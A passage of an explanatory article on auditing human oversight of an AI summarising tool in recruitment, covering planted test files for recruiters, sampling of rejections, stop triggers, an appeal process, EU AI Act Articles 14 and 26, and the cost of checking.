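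The example company could do the same with summaries. It would write fictional applications, give some of them a summary that omits an important fact, and mix them with the real ones. A recruiter passes if she records the fact or reports the summary as incomplete. At 3% of 9,000 applications, the company would need 270 test files, or about 68 for each of its four recruiters.

Buser and colleagues give a standard formula for how reliability changes with the number of tests. If *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the factor by which the number of tests changes, then:

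new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Using 68 tests instead of 100 reduces the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.61, which is too low to compare one recruiter with another. If the scores have consequences for an individual, Buser and colleagues strongly recommend at least 0.8, which would take about 170 tests per recruiter. The company can still estimate the share of errors that the whole team catches. If recruiters catch 216 of the 270 errors, or 80%, the true rate is probably between 75% and 85%. These figures assume that recruiters and applications vary about as much as security officers and bags do, which would need testing.

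The errors also have to be realistic and hard enough. Leaving a half-sentence about four volunteers out of a summary is a fair test, but describing a nurse as a pilot is too obvious to test much. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, officers found about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective. Recruiters would probably learn to recognise fake applications that all came from the same template.

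The company should not plant errors in real applicants' summaries, even though airports use real bags for their tests. A security officer can examine a bag again without harm, but a recruiter who has formed a poor opinion of an applicant may not fully change her mind. The company should tell recruiters that some files are tests, as the officers in the study knew about theirs, and make sure no fictional applicant takes up an interview place.

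An auditor could also run the equivalent of a covert test by submitting a fictional application through the public website. This would test the eligibility questions and duplicate detection as well.

### What does a clean sample of rejections prove?

Test files measure whether recruiters notice errors, but not how many real applicants were wrongly rejected. To estimate that, the company can ask an experienced recruiter to review a random sample of rejected applications that she has not seen before. The company should remove the summaries and reasons for rejection and mix in some successful applications, so that she doesn't know how each case ended.

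Suppose she reads 300 rejected applications and finds no wrongful exclusions. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all rejections were wrongful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. (Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit.) The company rejects about 9,000 people after the eligibility questions, so up to 90 of them could still have been wrongly excluded.

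| Rejections checked, with no wrongful exclusion found | 95% upper limit | Among 9,000 rejections | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 270 people | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 90 people | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 27 people | 167 hours |

If she finds one wrongful exclusion among the 300, the best estimate is that 30 people were wrongly excluded in total, but the upper limit rises to about 140.

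The calculation also assumes that she recognises every wrongful exclusion. If she spots only half of them, the upper limit after a clean sample of 300 doubles to 2%, or 180 people. Having two people read part of the sample separately would show how much they disagree. They will disagree most about borderline applicants, so they should compare each rejected applicant with the weakest people who got an interview, not with an ideal candidate.

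The company should also check where mistakes are most likely, such as files that recruiters closed within 30 seconds and applications with pages the tool couldn't read. Those results must stay out of the calculation, because suspicious cases are a poor guide to the rest. Both checks should take place before the rejection emails go out, while the company can still invite anyone who was wrongly excluded.

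### Who may stop the tool?

These checks achieve little if nobody has the authority to act on them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies against using an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

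At the example company, any recruiter should be able to switch the tool off for a vacancy without asking. Switching it on again should require the head of recruitment and somebody outside the department, such as the data protection officer, because the head of recruitment is under pressure to fill the vacancy. The company could agree on the triggers in advance:

- a score, rank or recommendation appears in any output;
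- the tool's account changes the status of an application;
- recruiters miss more than a quarter of the test errors;
- a large group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the highest;
- a sample contains a wrongful exclusion that began with a faulty summary.

The last two should lead to an investigation as well as a pause, since the tool may not be the cause. Somebody also has to reopen the cases already decided, because switching the tool off only protects applicants whose files come later. The example company can stop its tool and keep hiring, since its recruiters already open every application and would only work more slowly. A company that had let its tool filter out 8,400 people would have 700 hours of extra reading to do, so it would probably keep the tool running.

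Regular meetings also help, because problems that build up slowly may never set off a trigger. The Home Office meets fortnightly to review the successor to its visa streaming tool, including any proposed new risk profiles. The department still maintains that this tool routes applications and does not decide them, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of overstayers*.

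### How can an applicant challenge a result?

The ICO expects candidates to be able to contest an automated decision "in a timely manner". Time matters a lot in recruitment, because an applicant who wins her challenge after the company has filled every place gets little more than an apology. The example company could offer a procedure like this:

1. The rejection email gives the main reason and offers a copy of the summary.
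2. The applicant has 14 days to point out a mistake or something the company missed.
3. A recruiter who did not reject her reads her full application before seeing the summary or the original reason.
4. That recruiter can invite her to an interview, and the company keeps ten of its 300 places free until the challenges are over.
5. The company answers her in writing and records what caused any mistake.

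The woman with the repair workshop would only need to quote the sentence the summary left out. The company could also copy this real error in its next test files.

### What do Articles 14 and 26 require?

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems from December 2027. Article 14 mainly covers how the vendor designs the system, and Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it.

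Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a vendor must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
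- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

The vendor can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. An employer should check which it is getting, because a vendor could leave much of the work to the customer. The experiments on reviewers showed that people can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. A training slide might therefore satisfy the requirement that reviewers be aware of the bias, but the employer would still have to use test files to see whether the training had worked. Checking compliance is difficult enough that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) is devoted to it.

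According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that even using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay.

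The employer must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months if it controls them. A company that recruits once a year could meet this minimum and still delete one year's logs before it has the next year's to compare them with. Data protection law also limits how long it can keep the logs, so it should choose a period it can justify. It should also make sure its contract gives it access to any logs the vendor holds.

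Article 26 also requires employers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or *assists* in making them. An employer would therefore have to tell a rejected applicant about a high-risk ranking tool even if a recruiter had read her whole application. Article 26 would not require this for a summarising tool that qualified for the Article 6(3) exemption.

Neither article sets a minimum reading time, a sample size or an acceptable number of missed errors. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for certain biometric identification systems. An employer could therefore have a trained overseer, a stop button and six months of logs and still not know how many suitable people it had rejected.

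### Does checking use up the time saved?

The obvious objection is that an organisation buys such a tool to save time, and thorough checking takes the time away again. For the example company, this is largely true. Suppose that the summaries and links save recruiters one minute per application, or 150 hours in total. The checks might cost this much:

| Check | Hours |
|---|---|
| Second reading of 300 rejections | 50 |
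| Recruiters' time on 270 test files | 23 |
| Writing the test files | 20 |
| Reviewing logs, reading times and selection rates | 10 |
| Total | 103 |

That leaves 47 hours, worth £1,175 at £25 an hour, which may not pay for the software. The company could do all the checks in the first year and after every major update, and fewer in between, or it could decide that the tool isn't worth having.

The result depends heavily on scale, because a sample of 300 gives about the same upper limit whether a company rejects 9,000 people or 50,000. The tool would save 833 hours on 50,000 applications, and the same checks would use about an eighth of that time. On 1,000 applications, it would save 17 hours but the second reading alone would take 50, so a small employer would do better to read the applications without a tool.

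The objection is weakest for companies that let software exclude people. If recruiters read 600 applications and the tool rejects the other 8,400, the company saves 700 hours, and checking 300 of the rejections uses only 7% of that. An employer that says it has no time for the check is therefore hard to believe. But DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) calls properly reviewing every candidate a high bar at large volumes, and says many employers may accept automated decisions with safeguards instead. British law allows this, although these employers would have even more reason to check a sample, because nobody will otherwise have read those applications.

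Sampling also helps few people directly. If 90 of the 9,000 rejections were wrongful, a random 300 would contain only about three of them. The main benefit is finding out what went wrong. If all three applicants had sent scanned CVs that the tool couldn't read, the company could search for every other rejected applicant with a scanned CV. Rereading 250 of those applications would take about 42 hours, and would probably find far more wrongful rejections than rereading another 250 chosen at random.
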